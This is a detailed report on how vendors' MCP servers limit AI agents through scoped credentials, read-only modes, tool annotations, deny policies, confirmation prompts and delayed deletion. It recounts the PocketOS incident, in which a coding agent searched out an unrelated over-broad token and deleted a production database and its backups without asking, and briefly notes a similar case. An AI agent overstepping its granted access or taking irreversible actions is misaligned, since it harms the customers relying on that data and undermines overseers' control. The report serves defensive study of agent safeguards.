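Stripe, which processes online payments, issues restricted keys. For each kind of data, such as customers, invoices or refunds, the account holder chooses no access, read access or write access. Stripe's MCP server accepted these keys, and Stripe recommended them over the account's full secret key. An agent that answers billing questions could have a key that can only read invoices. But the settings don't limit amounts, so a key that can issue a five-dollar refund can also issue a five-thousand-dollar one.

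Supabase, which hosts databases, let users restrict its MCP server to a single project by adding the project's identifier to the server's address. This also removed the tools for managing the whole account, such as the one for creating projects. Without the identifier, the agent could work across the projects the user had given it access to. This limit helps a developer who keeps test and live data in separate projects. It doesn't help much if both are in the same project, because it doesn't distinguish between tables.

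GitHub's fine-grained tokens let a developer choose which repositories a token can reach and set read or write access separately for code, issues and other features. An organization can also require an administrator to approve such tokens before they work on its repositories. GitHub's older "classic" tokens are much broader, and one with the `repo` scope can reach every repository its owner can. Even fine-grained tokens have fairly coarse settings within a repository, because permission to write to the repository's contents covers deleting files as well as adding them.

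A limited credential's restrictions apply wherever someone uses it, even in a script that has nothing to do with MCP, whereas the AWS marks depend on the route a call takes. But a limited credential restricts an agent only if the agent can't also find a stronger one, and developers' laptops often hold several.

### Giving the agent an identity of its own

An AWS customer can get the same advantage by creating an IAM role for agents. A role is an identity that a person or program can take on temporarily. The developer adds the role's profile to the server's configuration (for example, `--profile agent-dev-role`), and the agent works with that role's permissions. If the role can't delete buckets, the agent can't use it to delete them by any route.

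The developer chooses the profile and can leave the line out, which weakens this protection. AWS suggests several ways to enforce narrower access. A permission boundary limits what a role can ever do, even if someone later gives it a broader policy. This is a useful safeguard on an agent's role, but on the developer's ordinary role it would limit the developer as well. A company can also tag its agent roles, for example with `Usage` set to `Agent`, and write an organization-wide rule that could deny any call that carries the MCP mark but comes from a role without the tag. If a developer left the profile out, S3 would then return an error instead of letting the agent use the developer's full permissions.

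Companies that write their own agents can narrow access for each tool call by attaching a session policy when the agent takes on its role. The agent can then do only what both the role and the session policy allow:

*permissions for this call = role's permissions ∩ session policy*

If the role can read and delete files but the session policy allows only reading, the agent can only read. If the session policy also allows creating databases but the role doesn't, the agent still can't create them. The agent can get fresh credentials for each tool, so that a tool that lists files can't delete them. This isn't possible with an off-the-shelf client such as Claude Code, whose users can choose a role but can't change how the program requests credentials.

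Customers who run their own MCP servers can have them attach a session tag, such as `AccessType` set to `AI`, and use it in rules much as they would use the marks that AWS adds. Because the tag comes from the customer's server, a rule based on it is reliable only if nobody has tampered with that server.

Google Cloud offers two kinds of separate identity for agents that run on its platform. A service account is an older type of software identity that several programs can share, while the newer Agent Identity is unique to each agent. Other identities can't impersonate an Agent Identity, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it. Google also ties an Agent Identity's access tokens to the agent's certificate, so a stolen token is much less useful. According to Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*, allow and deny policies for these identities are now generally available, so an administrator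 can limit an agent to particular resources without changing anyone else's access.

When a customer deletes an agent, Google leaves the permissions granted to its identity in the customer's policies as inactive entries, according to Google Cloud's product overview. These entries give no access, but they need cleaning up because they make the policies harder to review.

Separate identities also make it easier to cut an agent off, because the administrator can remove its permissions without affecting a person. With AWS's browser sign-in, revoking the refresh token stops the agent from getting new access tokens, but a token it already has can work for up to another hour, in which the agent can do a lot of damage. AWS tells administrators who need to stop an agent immediately to write a rule that denies requests from that sign-in session, using the key `aws:SignInSessionArn`. It would be sensible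 to have this rule ready before an emergency.

An agent that acts under its own identity can also give a user too much access. NHIMG, a commentary site on identities for software, points out that a company can identify an agent reliably and still let it do more than the person instructing it may do. Suppose a finance agent can read every salary because the head of finance needs it to, and the company then opens the agent to all staff. An intern could ask it for a colleague's pay, and the agent could open a file that the intern's own permissions would not allow. Google's Agent Identity lets an agent act on behalf of a user or on its own behalf, so a developer could have the agent open salary files only with the user's delegated access. If the agent uses its own permissions instead, the developer has to build a check on who is asking.

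## Which tools the agent gets, and whether it can change things

An agent can use its permissions only through its tools, and vendors divide their services into tools very differently. AWS and Google Cloud offer tools that accept almost any command, while other servers provide a separate tool for each operation. Most of the vendors compared below let an agent change data unless the customer turns on a read-only mode.

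### Narrow tools and general command tools

A narrow tool performs one operation and takes inputs in a fixed form. Google's server for Cloud SQL, its managed database service, consists mostly of such tools. Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud SQL remote MCP server* lists tools such as `create_instance`, `list_users` and `restore_backup`. The server has no tool for deleting an instance (a running database server), so an agent can't delete one through it, whatever the developer's permissions allow. The agent can still delete tables, because one tool runs any statement in SQL, the language for querying and changing databases.

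With a general command tool, the agent writes a command as a line of text and the server runs it. AWS's `call_aws`, which reaches most of the 15,000 AWS operations, works this way. By October 2026, Google had a similar server in preview for `gcloud` and `bq`, the command-line programs for Google Cloud and BigQuery. It provides hundreds of commands through two tools, `run_gcloud_command` and `run_bq_command`, according to Prosper Nwankpa and Adam Hwang of Google. The API directory APIs.io quotes their announcement in *Google Cloud puts hundreds of gcloud commands behind two MCP tools* (2026).

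A general command tool can give an agent abilities that a vendor left out of its other tools, even ones it left out on purpose. The Cloud SQL server has no tool for deleting a database instance, but if a company connects both Google servers, the agent could still try to delete one with `gcloud sql instances delete`, unless Google has blocked that command.

Microsoft's Azure server gives the agent one tool per service by default, such as one for storage and another for Key Vault, which holds passwords and encryption keys. Microsoft's *What are the Azure MCP Server tools?* calls this `namespace` mode. The server includes every service it supports unless the customer starts it with only certain services or a single tool, such as `azmcp_storage_account_get`.

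Vendors keep tool lists short mainly because every tool description takes up space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. If each description took 200 tokens (word fragments), listing Azure's 200 tools separately would use 40,000 tokens before the developer had typed anything, and listing 15,000 AWS tools separately would use three million.

Results use up space too. To find unused buckets, an agent making one call at a time might have to read thousands of file names. With `run_script`, it can write a program that goes through the files on AWS's side and returns one date per bucket. AWS gives saving space and speed as reasons for the tool.

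Some clients also limit how many tools they accept. In 2025, Visual Studio Code allowed at most 128 in one chat request and Cursor, another coding program, allowed about 40, so the full Azure list would not have fit in either. This reason to keep tool lists short is getting weaker, because in November 2025 Anthropic introduced a feature that lets a model search for tools and load only the descriptions it needs.

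Another reason, according to Nwankpa and Hwang, is that models have seen a great deal of public command-line documentation in training. A command also often bundles several steps and checks that an agent would otherwise have to arrange itself. But what a model learned in training can be out of date, so AWS's local API server has a companion tool, `suggest_aws_commands`, that takes a description in ordinary language and returns the five most likely commands with all their parameters. The server also checks that each command is valid before running it, which AWS presents as protection against a model's inventions. This check catches commands that don't exist, but not a correctly written command to delete the wrong bucket.

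### What the sandboxes protect

Vendors often run an agent's commands in a sandbox, but the sandbox mostly protects things other than the customer's cloud data. AWS's sandbox for `run_script` has no network access, so a script can't send a customer list directly to an outside website. But the script has the user's permissions, so the sandbox won't stop it from deleting every bucket without recent activity. Data can also leave through the same server's `get_presigned_url` tool, which creates S3 download links that work for anyone who has them until they expire.

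Google runs `gcloud` and `bq` commands in an isolated environment on its own infrastructure, with restricted network access and no stored credentials. A command therefore can't pick up a more powerful account's credentials and must use the caller's.

Google also blocks some commands outright. Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud CLI remote MCP server* lists several, including `gcloud auth`, which handles sign-in, and `gcloud iam service-accounts`, which manages software identities. Google warns that this list is incomplete and can change without notice. The tool's description, which the model reads, has a somewhat different list, printed in full in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*. It tells the agent never to run commands under `billing` or `config`, among others, and warns in capital letters that the tool can destroy resources. If the server doesn't enforce every item on that list, the remaining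 restrictions depend on the model following the description.

The same description tells the model to study any error, correct the command and try again. That helps with a mistyped option, but it is less helpful when IAM is set up to block the command, because the agent may then look for another way to get the same result.

AWS's local API server has no sandbox, so it can read and write any file that the user who started it can. AWS warns that `aws s3 sync`, which copies folders between a computer and S3, can overwrite entire directories without asking. The server blocks a few commands that start other programs, such as `emr ssh`. AWS says the server is meant for testing, development and evaluation, but the quick-start instructions also work with credentials for a live account.

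### What a reviewer can no longer see

A security reviewer can learn a lot from a list of narrow tools. If none of them sends mail, the server can't send mail. A general command tool appears in the list as one name and a text field, so the reviewer learns less from it. *Google Cloud puts hundreds of gcloud commands behind two MCP tools* makes this point about Google's server, adding that an agent could inspect only a command's own help text before running it.

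Logs have the same problem. According to Nwankpa and Hwang, Google's audit entry for a tool call can include the caller, the client and the IAM decision, but it leaves out the command. A reviewer would see that an agent ran something through `run_gcloud_command`, but not whether it listed virtual machines or deleted them. To find out, the reviewer would have to look for a matching entry from the service the command affected.

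Google's command-line server has a single OAuth scope, for viewing and managing data across all of Google Cloud. The Cloud SQL server has three, including one that is read-only. An administrator who limits agents by tool name can do little with `run_gcloud_command` except allow or block it entirely.

AWS customers can recover much of this control with IAM rules on individual actions. Reviewing the AWS server therefore requires reading the customer's IAM policies, which takes more time and expertise than reading nine tool names.

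Google's command-line server has one advantage for a reviewer, which is that it becomes available only when somebody enables its own API, Cloud CLI Execution. Enabling another product, such as BigQuery, doesn't turn it on. A company can check whether the API is on and ask whoever enabled it why.

General command tools also let a vendor offer every operation through its own server. Developers then have less reason to let an agent use a terminal, where the customer's rules for agents don't apply.

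### Read-only modes and their defaults

Vendors implement read-only mode in different ways. A server can hide from the model any tools that change things. Anyone can check this in the tool list, but a server with a general command tool would have to hide that tool completely. A server can also filter commands and queries, blocking any that would make changes. The same tool can then list buckets but not delete them, as long as the filter classifies every command correctly. For databases, a stronger method is to connect with an account that can only read. The database then rejects any change that gets past the server.

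The AWS setting, `READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY`, defaulted to "false" in the August 2025 documentation for the local API server. Microsoft's equivalent for Azure also defaulted to "false" as of March 2026. Couchbase, a database company, turns its setting on by default and recommends leaving it on (*Read-Only Mode*, 2026). The table adds GitHub, the database companies MongoDB and Supabase, the monitoring dashboard maker Grafana, and PagerDuty, which alerts engineers when something breaks. Those five rows describe late 2025. A vendor can change a default in any release, so anyone relying on a row should check it against the version in use.

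| Server | Setting | Before the customer changes anything | How it works | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS API server (local) | `READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY` | Agent can write | Filters each command | August 2025 |
| Azure | "Read only" | Agent can write | Allows no write operations; Microsoft doesn't specify whether it hides tools or refuses calls | March 2026 |
| Couchbase | `CB_MCP_READ_ONLY_MODE` | Read-only | Hides writing tools and filters queries | August 2026 |
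| GitHub | `--read-only`, or a header or address on the hosted server | Agent can write | Hides writing tools | Late 2025 |
| MongoDB | `readOnly` | Agent can write | Hides writing tools | Late 2025 |
| Supabase | `read_only=true` in the server's address | Agent can write | Hides writing tools and runs SQL as a read-only database user | Late 2025 |
| Grafana | `--disable-write` | Agent can write | Hides writing tools | Late 2025 |
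| PagerDuty | `--enable-write-tools` | Read-only | Hides writing tools until the user adds the setting | Late 2025 |

Six of the eight integrations start with write access. Product type doesn't explain the difference, since Couchbase, MongoDB and Supabase all sell databases and only Couchbase's integration starts in read-only mode.

In all of these, "can write" means that the server doesn't block writes, though the credential still might. An agent using a read-only MongoDB account gets errors when it tries to write, even if the server allows it. AWS and Couchbase both describe their read-only settings as an extra layer and tell customers to rely on permissions first.

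AWS customers have a specific reason to follow that advice, because AWS describes its filter in two ways that don't quite match. In one, the server runs only commands on a list of known read-only actions. In the other, the setting allows every operation whose access level in AWS's permissions reference isn't "Write". That reference has separate levels for "Permissions management" and "Tagging", so the second description, taken literally, would let an agent in read-only mode change who can open a bucket. The actual filter may well be stricter, but an administrator who gives the agent a role with AWS's ready-made `ReadOnlyAccess` policy doesn't have to guess.

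The AWS setting also covers only what happens in the cloud. Downloading a file from S3 counts as reading, even if the download overwrites a different file on the developer's laptop.

By default, Couchbase's server doesn't load tools such as `delete_document_by_id` and `drop_index`. It keeps the query tool but blocks any query that would modify data. To allow writing, the user changes one line in the client's configuration file to "false". A coding agent with permission to edit that file could make the same change, which would take effect the next time the server starts. A read-only database account would still block writes after that change.

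AWS can probably work out how many people turn on its read-only mode. Unless the user opts out, the local server reports to AWS whether `call_aws` ran in that mode.

### Tool annotations and why clients shouldn't trust all of them

MCP has four true-or-false annotations that describe a tool's behavior. The March 2026 post from Model Context Protocol lists their default values and how a client might respond to them.

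| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | Possible response by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, rather than only add | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Try again after a failure |
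| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Check the output for hostile text |

The specification released on 28 July 2026 keeps annotations optional and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). This is because a malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a client that relied on the label would skip the prompt that might have stopped the deletion. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, in the C# documentation, says clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

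The people who designed the labels disagreed about whether they would be useful. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The final version lets each client decide how much weight to give the labels. According to the March post, most clients treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it. This makes the rule about untrusted servers much weaker in practice, because these clients count even an unknown server as trusted once the user installs it.

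Vendors are unlikely to lie deliberately about the tools in their official integrations. AWS, for example, already stores the customer's buckets, so it has no need to trick an agent into deleting them. Mistakes and missing labels are more realistic problems. Many servers have no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious assumptions in the table. A client that ignores those assumptions treats an unlabeled deletion tool the same as a search tool. Users would have trouble noticing this, because as of March 2026 no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts.

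The four labels also leave out some important risks. A tool that fetches a password from Key Vault changes nothing and is safe to repeat, so the standard labels make it look harmless. Microsoft added its own label, "Secret", for tools whose output may contain passwords or keys. Microsoft can use this label in its own products, but other companies' clients can't be expected to recognize it.

General command tools are the hardest to label. Google marks `run_gcloud_command` as destructive and not read-only, which is correct for the most harmful commands it accepts but not for `gcloud compute instances list`, which only reads data. Model Context Protocol's description of its working group on annotations lists as an open question whether labels should be able to change from one call to the next. If they could, a server could mark a `call_aws` request as read-only when it lists buckets and as destructive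 when it deletes one.

### Google's rule against tools not marked read-only

The March post warns against using annotations as enforcement. Google Cloud still uses one in an enforced rule, with good reason, because it writes the annotations on its own servers and runs the permission system that checks them. It therefore doesn't have to trust annotations written by someone else.

Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a deny policy that applies to everyone in a project, folder or organization. It denies the permission for calling MCP tools whenever this condition is true:

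```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The part before the `==` looks up the tool's read-only label and returns `false` if the tool has none. IAM refuses the call if the result is `false`, so it blocks calls to unlabeled tools, in line with MCP's cautious assumption.

In an earlier version of the guide, Google Cloud said a customer might want this because an AI application can act differently each time it gets the same prompt, and because a server's provider may add tools. If Google adds a deletion tool to a hosted server and labels it correctly, the rule blocks it from the first day, even if the administrator never hears about it.

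In *How to build production-ready AI agents with Google-managed MCP servers* (2026), Lisa Shen and Daniel Strebel of Google show how the rule works with BigQuery. Their example is an agent that draws pictures of cities, which they imagine extending with a database of population figures. The agent should look up information but never insert, update or delete anything. With the rule in place, it can call `get_dataset_info` to read a description of the data, but IAM blocks every call to `execute_sql`, the tool that runs queries.

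This protects the data from damage, but it also prevents the agent from querying it. The agent could find out that a dataset of population figures exists but couldn't look up the population of Kyoto. That query only reads data, using the SQL command `SELECT`, but IAM still blocks it because the label applies to the whole tool rather than to each call.

In this case the rule may have blocked almost only harmless queries. Google's published tool list from 21 March 2026, six days before the post, restricts `execute_sql` to `SELECT` statements, but Google Cloud labeled the tool as destructive and not read-only. The label had some justification, because a `SELECT` statement can call a customer's own function, which could change something elsewhere. Shen and Strebel describe `execute_sql` as a tool that can modify data, either because of this possibility or because Google changed the tool that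 week.

Google has since split the tool in two. The new `execute_sql_readonly` accepts only `SELECT` statements, and Google Cloud labels it as read-only, so the rule should allow it. The original `execute_sql` now runs any statement BigQuery supports, including ones that delete whole datasets. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* shows that the description of `execute_sql` includes advice to use the read-only version where possible, but a model can ignore that advice.

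The split helps customers who use the rule, but it made the default riskier for those who don't. If a customer connected an agent when `execute_sql` could only read, that agent could later delete tables without the customer changing anything, provided its BigQuery permissions allowed it. A developer might also have set the client to always allow `execute_sql`, which was sensible when the tool could only read. If the client kept that setting, it now covers deletions too. Google could have avoided this by keeping the old name for the read-only tool and giving the more powerful one a new name.

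The table shows what the rule does to several requests, assuming that the caller has the ordinary permissions for each.

| Request | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a dataset | `get_dataset_info` | Goes through |
| Read population figures | `execute_sql` | IAM refuses |
| Read population figures | `execute_sql_readonly` | Goes through |
| Delete a row | `execute_sql` | IAM refuses |
| Delete a row | `execute_sql_readonly` | Passes the rule, but the tool returns an error |
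| List virtual machines | `run_gcloud_command` | IAM refuses |

BigQuery can charge by the amount of data a query processes, so an agent that only reads data could still run up a noticeable bill by scanning a very large table a hundred times. Both query tools have a `dryRun` option, which returns the amount of data a query would process without running it.

### Cloud SQL's separate address for reading

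Cloud SQL has the same pair of tools, `execute_sql` and `execute_sql_readonly`, and a separate address ending in `/mcp/readonly` for customers who want read-only access. Clients that connect to that address get five tools, including `execute_sql_readonly`, and none that makes changes.

A company might want both the read-only address and the deny policy. The deny policy refuses calls but probably doesn't shorten the list of tools the agent sees, since Google's servers return that list without asking the client to sign in, although MCP would let a server tailor it to what the caller is authorized to use. The agent may therefore try tools it can't use. The read-only address prevents this by hiding them. But the developer sets the address in the client and can change it at any time, while a deny policy stays in force until an administrator removes it.

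The separation matters for Cloud SQL because both query tools require the same ordinary permissions, `cloudsql.instances.executeSql` and `cloudsql.instances.login`. An administrator who grants these so that an agent can read has also met the IAM requirements for writing. To keep the agent to reading, the administrator can use the deny policy, grant only the read-only scope, or limit what the agent's database account can do.

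Google's own examples don't encourage customers to use the safer options. The setup instructions for Gemini CLI, Antigravity, Claude and ChatGPT all give the address that provides every tool. In one sample request, a user asks for shoes that cost more than $100, and the agent uses `execute_sql`, although the read-only tool would have been enough.

Google's command-line server has only two tools, `run_gcloud_command` and `run_bq_command`, and neither has a read-only version. Under the deny policy, IAM blocks every call to `run_gcloud_command`, including commands that only list machines or read error logs. Google Cloud warns that `run_bq_command` isn't limited to reading either, so IAM will block it too if it has the same label. An administrator who wants agents to diagnose problems from the command line could exempt one identity from the policy and give it only viewing permissions. The identity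 could then submit any command, but the ordinary permission check would reject those that change something.

The bucket request is easier to handle on AWS. A customer can deny only deletions by agents, so `call_aws` can still list candidate buckets for the developer to check. Google's rule is quicker to set up because it takes one condition and no knowledge of individual actions, but it also prevents the agent from producing that list through `run_gcloud_command`.

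### Whether write access should be the default

Much of the work people give agents involves changing something. If an agent can find the cause of an outage but can't correct the faulty setting, an engineer has to correct it by hand. Vendors that start with write access can also point out that customers already have a permission system, which a separate read-only switch partly duplicates. The switch may also give false confidence, since an agent in read-only mode can still read a password or overwrite a local file.

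According to the March post on annotations, developers who build autonomous agents often regard confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to rely on sandboxing. Sandboxing works for an agent that edits code on a disposable machine, where the worst outcome is losing the machine. It works much less well for the integrations compared here, because the agent's program runs inside the sandbox but any deletion happens outside it, at AWS or MongoDB, and affects the customer's real data.

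The best argument for starting in read-only mode is that a user who wants to write loses only a few minutes looking up the setting, whereas with write access on by default, a user who only wanted to read may not discover that the agent could write until it has deleted something. New users are also the least likely to know how an agent will interpret a vague request such as "clean this up".

There are two reasonable objections to this. If an unattended job fails at night because of a setting nobody knew about, its users can lose more than a few minutes. And a user who needs write access once may turn read-only mode off and never turn it back on, so the default would protect them for only a day or a week. How well it protects users in the long term depends on how many do that, and the vendors' documentation doesn't include figures.

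How easily the customer can reverse a change also matters. GitHub keeps the history of a project's files, so the customer can usually undo an agent's bad edit. A dropped database table may be lost permanently if the customer has no backup. Write access by default is therefore easier to defend at GitHub than at MongoDB or Supabase. It is hardest to defend for a tool like `call_aws`, where one text field accepts commands for both easily reversed changes and potentially permanent ones, including many worse than dropping a table.

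For databases and cloud accounts, the argument for starting read-only seems stronger. The vendor can limit the inconvenience to users by naming, in the error message for a refused change, the setting that would allow it. With PagerDuty's `--enable-write-tools`, anyone who reads the configuration file can also see that somebody chose to allow changes. When write access is the default, the file has no such entry, so a reviewer can't tell whether anyone made that choice.

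## Confirmation prompts and the ability to undo

When a customer's agent has write access, the remaining protections are refusing an action before it runs and undoing it afterward. Refusing depends on a person reading the confirmation prompt, and in the largest study so far, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### Asking from the client and from the server

A client can show a confirmation prompt before it sends a tool call. It can compare the call with the user's request and apply one rule to every connected server, but it often has little information about what the call would change. For the bucket request, Claude Code might show the command `aws s3 rb s3://reports-2019 --force`, which deletes a bucket and everything in it. The developer can't tell from the command whether the bucket holds test files or tax records.

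The server is closer to the data and could include such details in its confirmation prompt, which it sends through elicitation. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) on the July version of the standard gives the example "Delete 3 files?" A server may now send a prompt only while it is handling a request from the client, so every prompt traces back to something the user or the agent started.

This works only if the client supports it. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a client declares whether it supports elicitation and in which of two modes: a form inside the client, or a web address for the user to open. A server must not use a mode that the client hasn't declared. If the client declares neither, the server's developer has to choose between refusing the action, which makes the tool useless in that client, and running it without asking. Even when the client supports forms,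 the server generally can't tell whether a person or a program filled one in. A web page gives better evidence that a person responded, because the vendor can make the user sign in there.

Some servers instead require a confirmation argument in the tool call. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, has a local server that returns a preview of a destructive change and then requires a second call with `confirm: true`, according to Railway's documentation. The model writes the arguments, so it can set `confirm` to true itself. The preview gives the model another chance to notice a mistake, but a person sees the preview only if the client shows it.

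When an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to answer its confirmation prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model checks the agent's riskier actions in place of a person. If the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user to decide, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface. Ending the process is safer than continuing, but it can leave a job half finished.

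### What triggers a prompt at four vendors

| Server | What triggers a prompt | What the user sees | Before the customer changes anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | A tool that may return secrets, such as passwords or private keys | A request to confirm, shown by the client | On (March 2026) |
| AWS API server (local) | Any operation that isn't read-only | A request for consent, if the client supports elicitation | Off (August 2025) |
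| Google Workspace | Google speaks only of "built-in user confirmations" | Not clear from that phrase | Built in, according to Google |
| Railway (hosted) | Mainly tools that Railway marks as destructive | The client's own prompt, if the client acts on the mark | Marks are on, but the prompt depends on the client |

Microsoft labels the switch that turns off Azure's confirmations "Not recommended". It reserves the switch for trusted, automated environments where nobody can answer a prompt, and tells customers never to use it in production or with untrusted input. An unattended production job therefore has no approved way to fetch a secret through the server. Microsoft's examples all involve secrets rather than deletions, so a user who wants to be asked before the agent deletes a storage account should check that the client does this.

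When a user turns on the AWS setting `REQUIRE_MUTATION_CONSENT`, the server prompts for confirmation before every change, from adding a label to deleting a database, so prompts about serious changes appear among many trivial ones. Some clients also prompt before running any tool that isn't on their `autoApprove` list, which is empty in AWS's sample configuration. But a user who tires of these prompts and adds `call_aws` to the list approves almost everything AWS offers in advance.

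Google lists user confirmations, along with audit logging and admin controls, as features that should make security reviews easier. Administrators can learn more about these confirmations by having an agent make a harmless change, such as labeling a message, in each client their company uses.

Railway is a hosting company, but its server also manages customers' databases. Railway (2026) launched the hosted version in April with seven tools. It marked `accept-deploy`, which puts pending changes into effect, as destructive "so the client prompts before running it". The list now includes tools that drop database indexes, delete backups and restore a database to an earlier time, and Railway says some of its database tools ask for approval. Clients should also prompt before the agent starts another agent in Railway's cloud, because this costs money. In its security notes, Railway qualifies the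 claim in its launch post, saying that clients will prompt if they respect these marks.

### Whether people read the prompts

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. These users may not be careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted a danger.

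Anthropic got more direct evidence from a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor, did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers caught it 143 times (13.6%). The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

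Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that it allowed.

Anthropic ran this study in support of a change to its own product. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers working on their company's live database might be more careful. On the other hand, the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, while a command to delete the wrong bucket looks just like one to delete the right bucket. The exact figure may not apply in other settings, but the drop over a session is hard to explain if people were reading every prompt.

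Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

The automated check missed 17% of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's earlier test, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. The developer's request to delete the buckets "nobody uses" could lead to the same error, because it authorizes deletion without naming a bucket.

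Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This affects vendors that rely on the client to prompt users for confirmation. When Railway marks a tool as destructive, it expects a person to decide whether to run it, but in auto mode an automated check may decide instead. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

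### How many harmful actions get through

Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day and works 20 days a month, which makes 2,000 prompts. At an approval rate of 97%, the developer approves 1,940 and rejects 60. Suppose also that one prompt in 500 would do real harm, which makes four a month. The approval rate doesn't show how many of those four get through, because the 60 rejections could include all of them or none. The calculation needs the share of harmful actions that the developer catches:

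*harmful actions that pass = prompts × share that are harmful × (1 − share caught)*

With the testers' overall rate, this gives 2,000 × 0.002 × (1 − 0.136), or about 3.5 a month.

| Who checks | Share caught | Harmful actions that pass, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 3.3 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | 3.5 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3.8 |
| Auto mode | 89% | 0.4 |

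The one-in-500 rate is an assumption, and a developer who mostly edits code may see far fewer harmful prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, a developer who approved them at the testers' overall rate would still let through about two harmful actions a year. That may be acceptable if each one sets the developer back an hour, but not if one of them deletes the company's only copy of its customer records.

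Showing fewer prompts would probably help, but these figures suggest not by much, since the testers missed 83% even early in their sessions. More informative prompts might help more. A server's prompt could show that `reports-2019` contains 48,000 files, that someone last opened one in March, and that deletion is permanent. The study didn't test prompts like that.

### PocketOS and Railway

On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental firms. The agent was working in staging, the company's test copy of its system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.

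Crane, the company's founder, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway had given it access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send one command, `volumeDelete`, to Railway's API. The volume contained live data, and Railway deleted it and its backups in nine seconds.

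The API didn't require confirmation. The command didn't go through Railway's MCP server, so the marks on that server's tools had no effect. By Crane's account, the agent acted on its own initiative without asking anyone first. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but they didn't stop it.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once the company had reached Crane.

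Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the deletion easy to reverse. When a customer deleted a volume in the web dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying it, but it immediately destroyed volumes deleted through the API. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's forum, describes a customer who deleted the wrong volume with the same API command on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the waiting period and that the deletion was permanent. At least some of Railway's staff therefore knew about this difference, and Railway also warned in its API documentation that the command was permanent.

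Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms the main facts and lists what the company changed. API deletions now wait 48 hours too, and Railway delays deleting a volume's backups.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that it offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but admitted that customers could easily end up with a broader one than they needed, and promised to revisit this. Neither limits which operations an agent can perform. According to the pinned answer in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a forum thread from later that year, Railway still had no read-only tokens. The answer suggests instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, the same kind of protection that had failed at PocketOS.

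A Russian news report from July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes a similar accident elsewhere. An agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data.

### How delayed deletion works

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway had published the design of its waiting period in Abdelwahab, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. When somebody deletes a volume from the dashboard, the system goes through these steps:

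1. It checks that the person is an administrator and, if the account uses two-factor login, asks for the second factor.
2. It marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours away and emails the administrators.
3. It waits. If somebody cancels, it removes the mark and restores the volume.
4. If nobody cancels, it destroys the data permanently.

In the published code, the function for deleting volumes acts immediately unless the request specifies a delay. If a developer adds another way to delete volumes and forgets to specify the delay, it will delete them immediately. Cooper said that the endpoint in the PocketOS case was an old one without the delay. It would be safer to delay deletion by default and require an explicit option to skip the delay.

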